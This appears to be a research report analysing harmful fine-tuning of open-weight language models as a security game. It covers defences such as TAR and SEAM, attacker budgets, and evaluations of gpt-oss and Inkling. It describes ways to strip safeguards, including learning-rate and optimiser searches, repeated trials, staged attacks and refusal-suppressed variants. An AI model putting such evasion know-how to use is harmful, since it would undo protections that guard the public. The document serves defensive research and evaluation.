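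*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests setting φ to the harm score of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A weaker option is to require only that the defended model be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The paper accepts this as a research goal for difficult datasets, but not as a defence.

In the game, resistance becomes the winning condition. Stability and trainability are checks on the defender, like the correctness test for weight release schemes. Generalization follows from the order of moves, because the attacker picks the harmful data after the defender has published the weights.

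### Hitting times and certificates

A harm score usually comes from running a classifier on generated text, which makes it awkward to prove anything about. In the October 2026 paper that supplied the one-weight model, Rosati and colleagues count steps until the loss is low instead. The hitting time of an attack A on released weights θ is

τ(θ, A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

L is the loss on the attacker's dataset, θₜ is the model's weights after t updates, and ε is a chosen threshold. E denotes the average over random choices in the attack, such as the order of the training examples. If the average loss never falls to ε, the hitting time is infinite. The attack A specifies which weights to train, the optimiser, the rule for step sizes and the data sampling method.

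A certificate is a number B, computed from some property of the released weights, such that

B ≤ τ(θ, A) for every attack A in the attack family

If B is 10,000, no attack in the family succeeds in fewer than 10,000 updates. The bound has to hold for every release in a stated class, not only for one example. A certificate of one update is worthless, because the released model starts above the threshold and any successful attack needs at least one update. Rosati and colleagues also allow a clause on retained utility, under which an attack succeeds only if the model's usefulness falls by no more than a fixed amount. Their count starts after any preparation, such as rewriting the weights, so a claim about money or computation has to account for that preparation separately.

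In the one-weight model, a test at a single learning rate, or step size, gave a misleading picture of resistance, and a proof for a single step size does too. Take the loss ½(θ − 1)², release the model at θ = 0, and set the threshold at 0.005. After t updates with step size η, the loss is

L(θₜ) = ½(1 − η)^(2t)

The loss reaches 0.005 when (1 − η)^t falls to 0.1. For step sizes between 0 and 1, this gives

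τ = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − η), rounded up

| Step size | Hitting time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | never |

At a step size of 2, the weight alternates between 0 and 2 and the loss stays at 0.5, so no attack with that step size ever succeeds. A certificate ruling out such attacks would be true, as would a certificate of 230 updates for step size 0.01, but neither would apply to the other rows. A certificate of 22 updates holds for all step sizes up to 0.1, because the hitting time falls steadily as the step size rises towards 1. But the developer would then have to explain why an attacker can't take larger steps, and nothing in this model prevents that.

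Hitting times can also make an attack look harder than it is, because they are based on the average loss over runs. Suppose an attack ends with a loss of 0 half the time and a loss of 1 the other half. The average loss is 0.5, so the hitting time is infinite for any lower threshold. Yet an attacker who runs the attack twice and keeps the better result succeeds three times in four. A security game avoids this problem by scoring an attack by its probability of winning.

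A model can be harmful without having a low loss. For example, a model that gives accurate harmful answers in French would have a high loss on a dataset of English ones. A certificate about loss therefore rules out harm only if every model past the harm threshold also has a loss of at most ε on the dataset used, which is hard to establish for a language model.

### The assembled game

The following game combines these parts, and none of the papers above states it in full. The rules first fix an attack family, a budget, the harm threshold φ and a capability threshold κ.

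1. The defender publishes weights θ, which must pass the stability and trainability checks.
2. The attacker receives θ, a description of the defence and all other public models.
3. The attacker works within the budget and the attack family, and outputs a model M′.
4. The challenger draws new test questions and measures H(M′) and C(M′).
5. The attacker wins if H(M′) > φ and C(M′) ≥ κ.

The attacker has to commit to a model before the challenger draws the questions, because otherwise the attacker could win by memorising the answers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Their training data included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, so they had to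 use other tests to measure the result.

A certificate larger than the budget would imply that the attacker never wins, if attacks are deterministic and harm requires a low loss. Without a certificate, the developer can still state an upper bound on the attacker's probability of winning, as in concrete security.

### Why the game needs both thresholds

The attacker could win with the unchanged release if the game had no harm threshold, or with a broken model if it had no capability threshold. *Representation Noising* includes an example of the second case. As a control, the researchers trained a language model with random initial weights on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. It scored 0.86 on their harm classifier, compared with 0.74 for Llama-2-7B-chat after the same attack, even though it had only learned to mimic the text in the dataset.

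In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with attacks on working models. Their benchmark searches over training settings for the attack that raises the harm score most. When the search ignored capability, full fine-tuning cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59 to 18 per cent. They therefore count only attacks that lower the MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth.

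A relative limit like this needs care when the defence itself damages the model. One defended version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model, though part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format. If the attacker may lose a tenth of the defended model's score, the attacked model has to score only about 16 per cent. If κ were fixed at 40 per cent, the attacker would probably fail with this model, but only because the defence had already damaged it so badly. The stability check in step 1 excludes such a release.

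### Defences that aim at the capability threshold

Most defences try to keep the harm score down. A self-destructing model lets it rise, if necessary, but makes the attacker pay for it in capability. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed a defence of this kind called SEAM, building on a 2023 proposal by Henderson and colleagues. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_use the gradient on ordinary data. A small attack step with learning rate η changes the loss on ordinary data by about

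−η · (g_use · g_harm)

SEAM trains the weights so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. Their dot product is then negative, so each step towards harm increases the model's loss on ordinary tasks. SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, so the attacker has to take more of these steps. *CTRAP* (2025) describes another defence that degrades a model's core capabilities in response to harmful training.

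In Wang, Zhu and Wang's explicit version of the two-threshold rule, a model is compromised if its harm score exceeds 10 per cent while its average on four standard tests stays above 30 per cent. The undefended model averaged 51.6 per cent, so an attack can succeed under this rule even if it greatly reduces the model's capability. No attack in their main experiments met both conditions, but one in a side experiment did. When the harmful data came from categories that SEAM hadn't trained on, the gentlest attack produced a harm score of 11.7 per cent and a capability score of 49.7 per cent. SEAM still reduced the harm, since the same attack took the undefended model to 27.1 per cent.

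The one-weight model shows why the idea is attractive. If the model is useful only while θ is below 0.2 and harmful only when θ is above 0.9, no value satisfies both conditions, so no attacker can win at any step size. But if the model has two weights, a for harmful requests and v for ordinary ones, the attacker can train a, leave v alone, and win in one step. Rosati and colleagues use a similar two-part model in one of their proofs. SEAM has to make billions of weights behave like the single one. Opposed gradients at the released weights achieve this only for small steps on similar data, and further from those weights an attacker may find directions that separate the two tasks. The attacker also keeps the original download, so they lose one training run if the model collapses.

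### Subtracting what the attacker could do anyway

An attacker may be able to pass both thresholds without using the release at all. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. If one of them is harmful and capable enough, the attacker can submit it and win, and the game as it stands would count this against the defender. The remedy is to compare two attackers with the same budget:

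advantage = Pr[win with θ and the other public models] − Pr[win with the other public models only]

Each probability is for the best attacker within the budget and the attack family. The advantage can't be negative, since the attacker who has θ can ignore it. The capability threshold κ has to be a fixed score in this version, because the attacker without θ has no original model to measure a percentage drop against.

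The subtraction removes every win an attacker could achieve equally well without the release, such as by submitting somebody else's uncensored model or spending the whole budget on fine-tuning a different public model. If the game had no capability threshold, the subtraction would also remove the win from the random network that mimicked harmful text. The remaining wins depend on something the release adds, such as knowledge or skill that other public models lack.

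Suppose that attackers win 80 per cent of the time without the release, 85 per cent with the defended release and 95 per cent with an undefended version. The defended release gives attackers an advantage of 0.05, and the defence lowers their probability of winning by 0.10. Both comparisons are necessary. A small advantage alone doesn't show that a defence works, since an unprotected model that is weaker than everything already public has an advantage of zero. If the thresholds φ and κ are so low that every attacker wins with or without the release, the advantage is zero even for a very dangerous release, so it is safer to report results for several thresholds.

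Policy documents call a similar comparison marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Wallace and colleagues estimated it for gpt-oss by simulating an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Their training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while maintaining capability. They compared the result with three other open-weight models and concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability. But they didn't fine-tune the other models, which they acknowledge underestimates what those models could do. The comparison therefore gives an attacker without gpt-oss no training budget, and it probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

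Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* applies the same standard to Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models the company released in 2026. The company fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and judged them comparable to existing open-weight models. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tests of tampering, so even the first probability in the formula is unknown.

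The advantage also depends on the attacker's budget. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A release may therefore help a well-funded attacker but not a poorly funded one.

A baseline made of public models rises with every release. If ten releases each add 5 percentage points, the attacker's chance of winning can go from 30 to 80 per cent, even though each release looks acceptable by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect. One remedy is to fix the list of public models at some date and measure all later releases against it.

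### The AIOracle game

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define a much more general game. Their AIOracle is any AI system with a learning phase, which may have several rounds, and an answering phase. Four flags determine what the attacker may do:

- see_model lets the attacker inspect the model after a round of training.
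- inject_learn lets the attacker change the training data for a round.
- inject_infer lets the attacker choose the background material that the model reads along with a prompt.
- black_box lets the attacker put questions to the finished model.

At the end of the game, the attacker chooses a prompt and the system answers it. A harm predicate, a yes-or-no test, determines whether the answer is correct, useful and harmless. The attacker wins if the answer fails this test, unless a second predicate classifies the attack as trivial. For example, it is trivial to train the model to believe that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can.

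Harmful fine-tuning of a downloaded model doesn't quite fit this game. The see_model flag lets the attacker study the weights, but the final answer still comes from the developer's copy. Adding a last round of training with inject_learn switched on would let the attacker choose the data, but the training algorithm would still be the developer's. That describes a hosted fine-tuning service better than a downloaded file. To cover open weights, the game would have to let the attacker submit their own model.

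The two games also treat a ruined model in opposite ways. Useless answers fail the harm predicate, so an attacker who ruins an AIOracle wins, which makes sense for a company that has to keep a service running. In the fine-tuning game, an attacker who ruins the model loses, because a ruined private copy harms nobody.

Excluding trivial attacks is harder. A broad reading of the elephant example would count all harmful fine-tuning as trivial, since the attacker also trains the model on something and then asks for it. Villa and colleagues don't give a formula for the trivial-attack predicate, but say that it should depend on how the attacker changed the data and on the final exchange. Subtracting the baseline, in which the model isn't released, separates trivial attacks from the rest. An attacker who teaches the model to recite a document they already own could do the same with another public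 model, so this adds nothing to the advantage.

Villa and colleagues subtract a different baseline. They define advantage as Pr[win] − (1 − p), where p is a guaranteed probability of a good answer when nobody attacks. This removes the mistakes the system makes even without an attack. The developer should have to use the highest value of p that holds, since a lower one makes the same system look more secure.

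They also state that nobody can implement the harm predicate. It can appear in a definition or a proof, but a test has to use a measurable score instead.

### What the scores measure

The score has to suit the safeguard. Refusal training is meant to make a model decline harmful requests, even if it could still fulfil them, so testers can check it by measuring how often the model complies. If the developer instead filtered the training data to keep harmful knowledge out of the model, testers have to test for that knowledge.

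The simplest test of willingness counts refusals. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most earlier automatic graders overrated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a safeguard. The graders gave high scores to models that were willing to answer but unable to answer usefully. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how large the error can be. When its experiments repeated harmful requests to a model without changing them, a search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100 per cent, grading by a language model gave 50 per cent, and an informal manual review gave 42 per cent. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) suggests that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

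TamperBench uses the StrongREJECT grader, which scores answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness. This is better than counting refusals, but a wrong answer can still score well if it is detailed and confident. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 between StrongREJECT and three other harm scores, so an attack may pass the threshold on one score and miss it on another.

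A low harm score can mislead as well. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a free-response test of biological risk because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it, it outscored human experts on the same test but remained far below them at debugging laboratory protocols. Whether this model counts as harmful therefore depends heavily on the choice of test.

Multiple-choice questions can test knowledge without relying on a grader's opinion. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) contains 4,157 of them on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, to avoid publishing the information itself. A model could learn these surrounding facts without the dangerous ones, so the benchmark is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

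The multiple-choice format causes further problems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common procedure, applied to WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. A program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D and picks the highest, so the model never writes an answer. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The report cautions that a higher score doesn't by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

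Some answers are also easy to guess. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions after an attack meant to restore removed knowledge. Accuracy rose on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21, but in only one of the other seven. Some of the apparent relearning may therefore be the model getting better at guessing which option looks right, although 28 questions are too few to be sure.

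*BenchMarker* (2026) checks multiple-choice items for shortcuts by showing a model only the answer options and asking it to choose one and reconstruct the question. If the model chooses correctly but reconstructs the wrong question, the item probably contains a shortcut. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a language model to identify the WMDP biology questions that also work without answer options, so that testers can ask them as open-ended questions.

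Even an excellent test of a model doesn't measure how much a person would gain from using it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy rose about three and a half times. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found weaker results in a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. The models helped novices start tasks and get further through the protocols, but participants who used them more didn't perform better. One explanation the study considers is that benchmarks overestimate how useful the models are to untrained people.

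Capability is easier to measure, but a strict threshold requires precision. Hossain and colleagues justify relying on MMLU-Pro by showing that when it falls by at least 10 per cent, four other capability scores do too in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. But the winning condition depends on whether the other abilities are preserved when the MMLU-Pro score is. They also used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a score of 45 per cent a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, almost as much as the 4.5 points that the attacker may lose. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error somewhat. But an attacker who tries 40 settings and keeps the best result can still pass partly by luck, so the challenger should retest the chosen model on new questions.

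## Setting the attacker's resources

The fine-tuning game needs an attack family and a budget before either side moves. A claim that a safeguard "survives 500 steps of fine-tuning" does not specify which data the attacker has, how much of it goes into each step, or how many attempts the attacker gets, and any of these can change the result. A complete claim covers eight resources: data, training steps, computation, tuning trials, the choice of optimiser, knowledge of the defence, preparation before training, and permission to change the architecture.

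### Data and training steps

The simplest measure of an attacker's data is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, with repeated passes counted separately. But a token count doesn't show where the data came from. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their TAR defence on models meant to lack hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For biology, two of their 26 attacks used hazardous texts that hadn't been used to train the defence. They couldn't obtain equally good unseen data for the other two subjects and ran only 24 attacks on each, so those results give little evidence about an attacker who brings new data. A claim that doesn't specify the data also leaves unclear whether the attacker may practise on questions like those in the final test, which matters a great deal for TAR.

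The data and computing power used in a training step depend on the batch size, the number of text passages that the program averages over before updating the weights. All the biology attacks on TAR ran for 500 steps, but their batch sizes were 32, 64 or 128, so their totals ranged from 16,000 to 64,000 passages. If a claim limits the number of steps but not the batch size, an attacker can stay within the limit and still use any amount of data and computing power.

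### From steps to operations

Counting operations puts attacks of different shapes on one scale. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's output, and about four more to find the gradient. Training therefore costs roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights. For a model with 8 billion of them, 500 steps of 8 passages of 512 tokens come to about 2 million tokens, and so to about 10¹⁷ operations. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, would cost about 7 × 10²³ operations on 15 trillion tokens. That is seven million times as much.

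The times below assume a single GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, a modest rate for a data-centre chip.

| Training run, 8 billion parameters | Tokens | Operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, batch size 8 | 2 million | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 16 minutes |
| 500 steps, batch size 64 | 16 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 2 hours |
| 1 per cent of pretraining | 150 billion | 7 × 10²¹ | 2.3 years |
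| Full pretraining | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | 230 years |

Tamirisa and colleagues assume a compute-bounded attacker and give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit. They set a limit because an attacker with more resources could train an unprotected model from scratch, but that reasoning supports a far higher number. One per cent of the pretraining compute is enough for about 37 million steps at a batch size of 8, or 4.6 million at 64. A limit of 500 needs another justification, such as assuming that attackers have very few resources or give up very quickly, which is hard to defend when the attack takes minutes or hours of GPU time.

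The 500-step limit probably has more to do with how much compute the defender could use. TAR's training ran for 750 rounds, each simulating a 64-step attack, so the defender simulated 48,000 attack steps to resist 500. Longer simulated attacks made the resistance last longer but took more compute. In five repeats of a 1,000-step attack, the model resisted consistently for the first 500 steps, and after that the result depended on the order of the training data.

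The formula leaves out memory, and too little memory can stop an attacker who has plenty of time. It also overestimates the compute for LoRA by about 50 per cent, because LoRA needs no gradients for the original weights, and underestimates the compute for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many answers before each update. A claim should therefore state the operations and the hardware as well as the steps.

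### TAR at five learning rates

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, published in February 2026, tested TAR again with a different setup. The attack trained the model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP and tested it on 255 others. It used a batch size of 6 and ran for 510 steps (three passes through the questions), or until the model passed 60 per cent accuracy. A run also ended, and counted as a failed attack, if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. The learning rates below are multiples of the smallest one, and the step counts are averages over three runs.

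| Learning rate | Steps to 60%, TAR | Steps to 60%, undefended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reached in 510 | 93 |
| 5 | 126 | 30 |
| 8 | 76 | 20 |
| 10 | 66 | 20 |
| 30 | 66 | 10 |

A developer who had tested only the smallest rate could truthfully report that TAR withstood 510 steps, with the score rising only from 29 to 31 per cent. With a budget of 500 steps, the claim that TAR withstands the attack holds only if the attack family contains that rate alone. With a budget of 100 steps, it holds only for the two smallest of the five rates. With a budget of 50 steps, TAR withstands all five, while the undefended model still fails at four. TAR therefore slows the attack by a factor of between three and seven at the rates where both models reached the mark, but the guarantee for the whole family is 66 steps, or fewer than 400 questions at a batch size of 6.

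TAR's lower starting score could explain some of its delay, but not most of it. TAR began at 29 per cent and had to gain 31 points, while the undefended model began at 48 per cent and had to gain 12. Another model in the same experiment, whose developers had used a method called ELM to remove hazardous knowledge, started at 20 per cent but needed only 120, 33, 30, 23 and 20 steps at the five rates. The choice of undefended model also makes little difference. TAR's developers built it from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is slightly older than the undefended model in the table and took 93, 26, 26, 20 and 16 steps.

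TAR did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, where its biology score after an attack averaged 35 per cent, and this is harder to explain. An unusual learning rate can't be the whole answer, because the two largest rates lie on either side of one that Tamirisa and colleagues used often. The training data is a likelier cause, because their attacks used biology texts while the February attack used questions in the same format as the test. The undefended model gained 12 points from about 60 questions, so it was probably learning how to answer the test more than it was learning biology. The scoring also differed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 70.5 per cent on WMDP biology questions in one paper and 51 per cent in the other, so a threshold of 60 per cent doesn't mean the same thing in both. The February tests also used publicly shared versions of the defended models, so the TAR model may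 not have been identical to the one its developers tested.

A claim about a safeguard should still specify what data the attacker has. The WMDP benchmark is public, so an attacker can train the model on its questions. This makes the benchmark less informative about whether dangerous knowledge has come back, so the rules should specify whether the attacker may do it.

### Trials and optimisers

An attacker doesn't know the best learning rate in advance and has to search for it. One fair way to count the search is to add up the steps of every attempt. Suppose an attacker trains five copies of TAR in parallel, one at each rate in the table, and stops as soon as one copy reaches 60 per cent. This takes about 66 steps per copy, or 330 in all, so the attacker succeeds whether a budget of 500 steps applies to each attempt or to the total. With a budget of 100 steps, the choice might change the result,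 because an attacker limited to 100 in total could make only one full attempt and would have to guess the rate correctly.

If a claim doesn't mention trials, the attacker has an unlimited number of them. This matters most when an attack's success depends partly on chance. An attack that works one time in five has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of working at least once in five independent attempts. The February experiment appears to include a real case. Against the GradDiff defence, the attack at the second-smallest rate took 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures are consistent with one run that used all 510 steps without success and two that succeeded after about 80. An attacker would keep one of the fast runs, so the average makes the defence look nearly three times as strong as it was.

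Averaging over attacks also hides weak spots. Tamirisa and colleagues report an average biology score of 35 per cent after 26 attacks, compared with 70.5 per cent for a model with no defence. They acknowledge that some attacks did much better than others, especially those using LoRA-style fine-tuning or learning rates unlike those in TAR's training. Only two of the 26 used LoRA. In the game, the attacker chooses the single best attack, so adding more attacks that fail would lower the average score without making the model any safer.

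The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Most people fine-tune language models with AdamW, which, unlike plain gradient descent, adjusts the step for each weight using earlier gradients. The attacks on TAR used four optimisers, and all the simulated attacks in its training used AdamW. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports a second set of runs on the ELM model, separate from those above, that compared optimisers. The fastest attack took 26 steps with AdamW, 36 with Sophia and 60 with AdaHessian, the last two being optimisers that also estimate how the slope changes from place to place. With a newer optimiser, Muon, it took 316. A developer who had tested only with Muon would have overestimated the resistance about twelvefold, although Muon might have done better at learning rates outside the three tested. The paper also found that optimisers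 of this kind undid earlier defences very easily.

The amount of computation per step also depends on the optimiser. AdaHessian does extra work at every step to estimate the curvature, so 60 steps with it take more computation than 60 with AdamW. A developer can account for this by listing the optimisers a claim covers and setting the budget in operations. Naming only one optimiser is legitimate if the developer can explain why an attacker would use it, but the attacker could still install another.

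### Knowledge, preparation and architecture

Knowledge can't be measured in steps or dollars, so a threat model has to list what the attacker knows: the published description of the defence, the code, the data used to build it, and perhaps the original model. Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret key. A downloaded model has no secret key, so under the same convention the attacker knows everything.

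A threat model can assume a weaker attacker if the claim it supports is also weaker. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* distinguishes a safety setting, in which people might remove a safeguard by accident, from a security setting with motivated attackers. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer records, for example, isn't searching for a weakness in the defence. For that case, a developer could reasonably test a few common fine-tuning settings and claim only that the safeguard protects against accidents. It would be a mistake to quote the same result as evidence about attackers who have read the paper describing the defence.

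TAR's development shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. Earlier versions were broken by an attack that combined harmless and hazardous training phases. After this attack, the biology score was 59 per cent when Tamirisa and colleagues had left such attacks out of TAR's training, but only 30 per cent when they had included them. They regard this as evidence that developers can patch particular weaknesses. However, a patch does not reach copies that have already been downloaded.

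The harmless phase in that attack is also a reason to count preparation. Before starting on the harmful data, an attacker may continue training the model on ordinary text, or rescale some of its weights without changing any output. If the count begins only with the harmful data, a long, resource-intensive attack can look short. The safest rule is to count everything the attacker does after receiving the weights toward a single limit. A separate limit for preparation makes sense when one person can prepare a model and share it with many attackers, who then need only the short second phase.

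Changing the architecture means altering the model's structure in any way, such as by adding layers. A complete ban would exclude even LoRA, which is among the most common ways of fine-tuning, so the rules should say which additions they allow. Larger changes can make a step count misleading. In an attack on SpecDef, a defence that makes training unstable by rewriting the weights, adding layers let the attacker train in fewer steps but raised the average time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds and memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes. A limit on operations and memory would account for these increases, while a claim that excluded extra layers would not cover this attack.

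### The budget OpenAI gave its attacker

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach to TAR's when it assessed gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed that attackers would remove the model's safeguards and asked how dangerous the result could become. Wallace and colleagues gave their simulated attacker technical expertise, strong tools for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars, but not the ability to train a comparable model from scratch.

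If an hour on a GPU costs $2, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours. At the speed assumed earlier, that is about 2 × 10²³ operations, which is nearly two million times as many as 500 small steps on an 8-billion-parameter model and about a quarter of the compute needed to pretrain that model. An attacker with $4 million could therefore pay for the whole pretraining run, if they had the data and the skill. Whether an attacker with a seven-figure budget could train a model from scratch depends on the model's size. For a small model, the assumption that they could not depends more on their lack of expertise than on their lack of money.

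The attack used reinforcement learning, in which a program lets the model attempt tasks and rewards the better attempts. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. For biology, the researchers also trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. They had found that the model lagged furthest behind experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into existing protocols to create extra training data. They note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of these datasets.

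For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model had a command line and a browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing, but the cybersecurity training made no clear difference to the professional challenges. None of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. They attribute this to general weaknesses that more hacking practice didn't fix, such as poor time management and giving up too early. They also list reasons why a better attack might exist, including small datasets, simple tools and no attempt to restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered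 from the original training data. One study that assumes a seven-figure budget therefore doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve with that money.

An attacker's resources also include the number of times they can use the model on one task after training. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from a fitted curve to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. Someone searching public source code for flaws could fail that many times in private, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention. A winning condition that scores one answer per question therefore suits attacks on live systems better than private searches for flaws.

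Wallace and colleagues in effect limited the comparison models' resources too. They ran DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without the same fine-tuning, and tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a product apparently based on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what a browser might add. For closed models, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as a stand-in for what attackers could get by jailbreaking it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of the biology tests and all of the cybersecurity ones. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

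METR (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release. One of its six urgent recommendations was to clarify the assumptions about computing power, expertise and access to data for attackers with few resources, and it judged that the published threat model did so. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, though METR's own table adds up to eight. METR was less satisfied with the winning condition. OpenAI told METR that it had registered thresholds for High biological and chemical capability internally in advance, but didn't share them, so outsiders don't know what score would have counted as a win.

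OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR also points out that the threat model excludes better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines took a similar approach with Inkling, combining internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The outside tests covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and cyberattacks, and behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make existing dangers easier to exploit. That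 question concerns the attacker's resources as much as the model, because a model that adds no new knowledge can still reduce the effort an attacker needs.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes using "refusal-suppressed variants", versions trained or altered so that they rarely refuse, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The card gives no budget for producing them, so a reader can't tell whether the conclusion that Inkling adds no material risk covers an attacker with a week of GPU time or one with the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed. Testing these variants also measures only what the model already knows, while an attacker with good data might teach it more.

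The card shows why counting operations isn't enough to measure an attacker's resources. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token, and the formula uses the smaller number. Training for 500 steps, each on 8 passages of 512 tokens, therefore takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, only five times as many as for the 8-billion-parameter model. But all 975 billion parameters have to fit in memory. Running the full version takes at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory, or sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, and a compressed version still needs 600 gigabytes. Ordinary full fine-tuning needs even more memory than running the full version. An attacker might have enough computing time but no suitable machine, though they could rent one or use a hosted fine-tuning service. The operator of a hosted service can at least watch what its customers train.

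Pretraining a model like Inkling is too expensive for most attackers. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* reports 45 trillion tokens of training data, which implies about 10²⁵ operations and a cost of roughly $60 million at the prices assumed above. For a model of this size, it makes more sense to exclude attackers who could train one from scratch.

### Attackers in tiers

The vocabulary for describing attackers is more developed for weight theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sorts hacking operations into five tiers. It defines each tier by the number of people, time and money involved, and by the infrastructure and access the attackers already have. The last column below, which is not from RAND, shows how much GPU time each entire budget would buy at $2 an hour.

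| Tier | People and time | Budget | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | one person, several days | $1,000 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Opportunistic professionals | one person, several weeks | $10,000 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | ten people, several months | $1 million | 2 × 10²³ |
| Leading state-level institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| The most capable institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ |

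The amateur, RAND's lowest tier, could afford about 1,800 runs of 500 small-batch steps against an 8-billion-parameter model, or around 230 runs at the batch size that TAR's developers mostly used. A safeguard claim limited to one such run therefore assumes an attacker with fewer resources than RAND's weakest. OpenAI's simulated attacker has about the budget of the third tier, and the fourth tier could afford to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter model twice.

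The tiers don't apply directly to fine-tuning. Stealing weights means getting past a company's guards, networks and staff, and the company may notice and respond. Someone who has downloaded a model faces no such opposition and can take as long as they like. Hacking skill doesn't help with fine-tuning, and a good machine-learning engineer with $1,000 may do better than a criminal gang with $1 million. A developer could still describe attackers along several dimensions, replacing infrastructure and access with data and machine-learning experience. It could then define tiers for fine-tuning and say which tier a safeguard is meant to stop.

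### One success can be enough

An attacker who removes a safeguard from an open-weight model can publish the modified version for anyone to download. Later users then need no training budget or skill to get a model without the safeguard.

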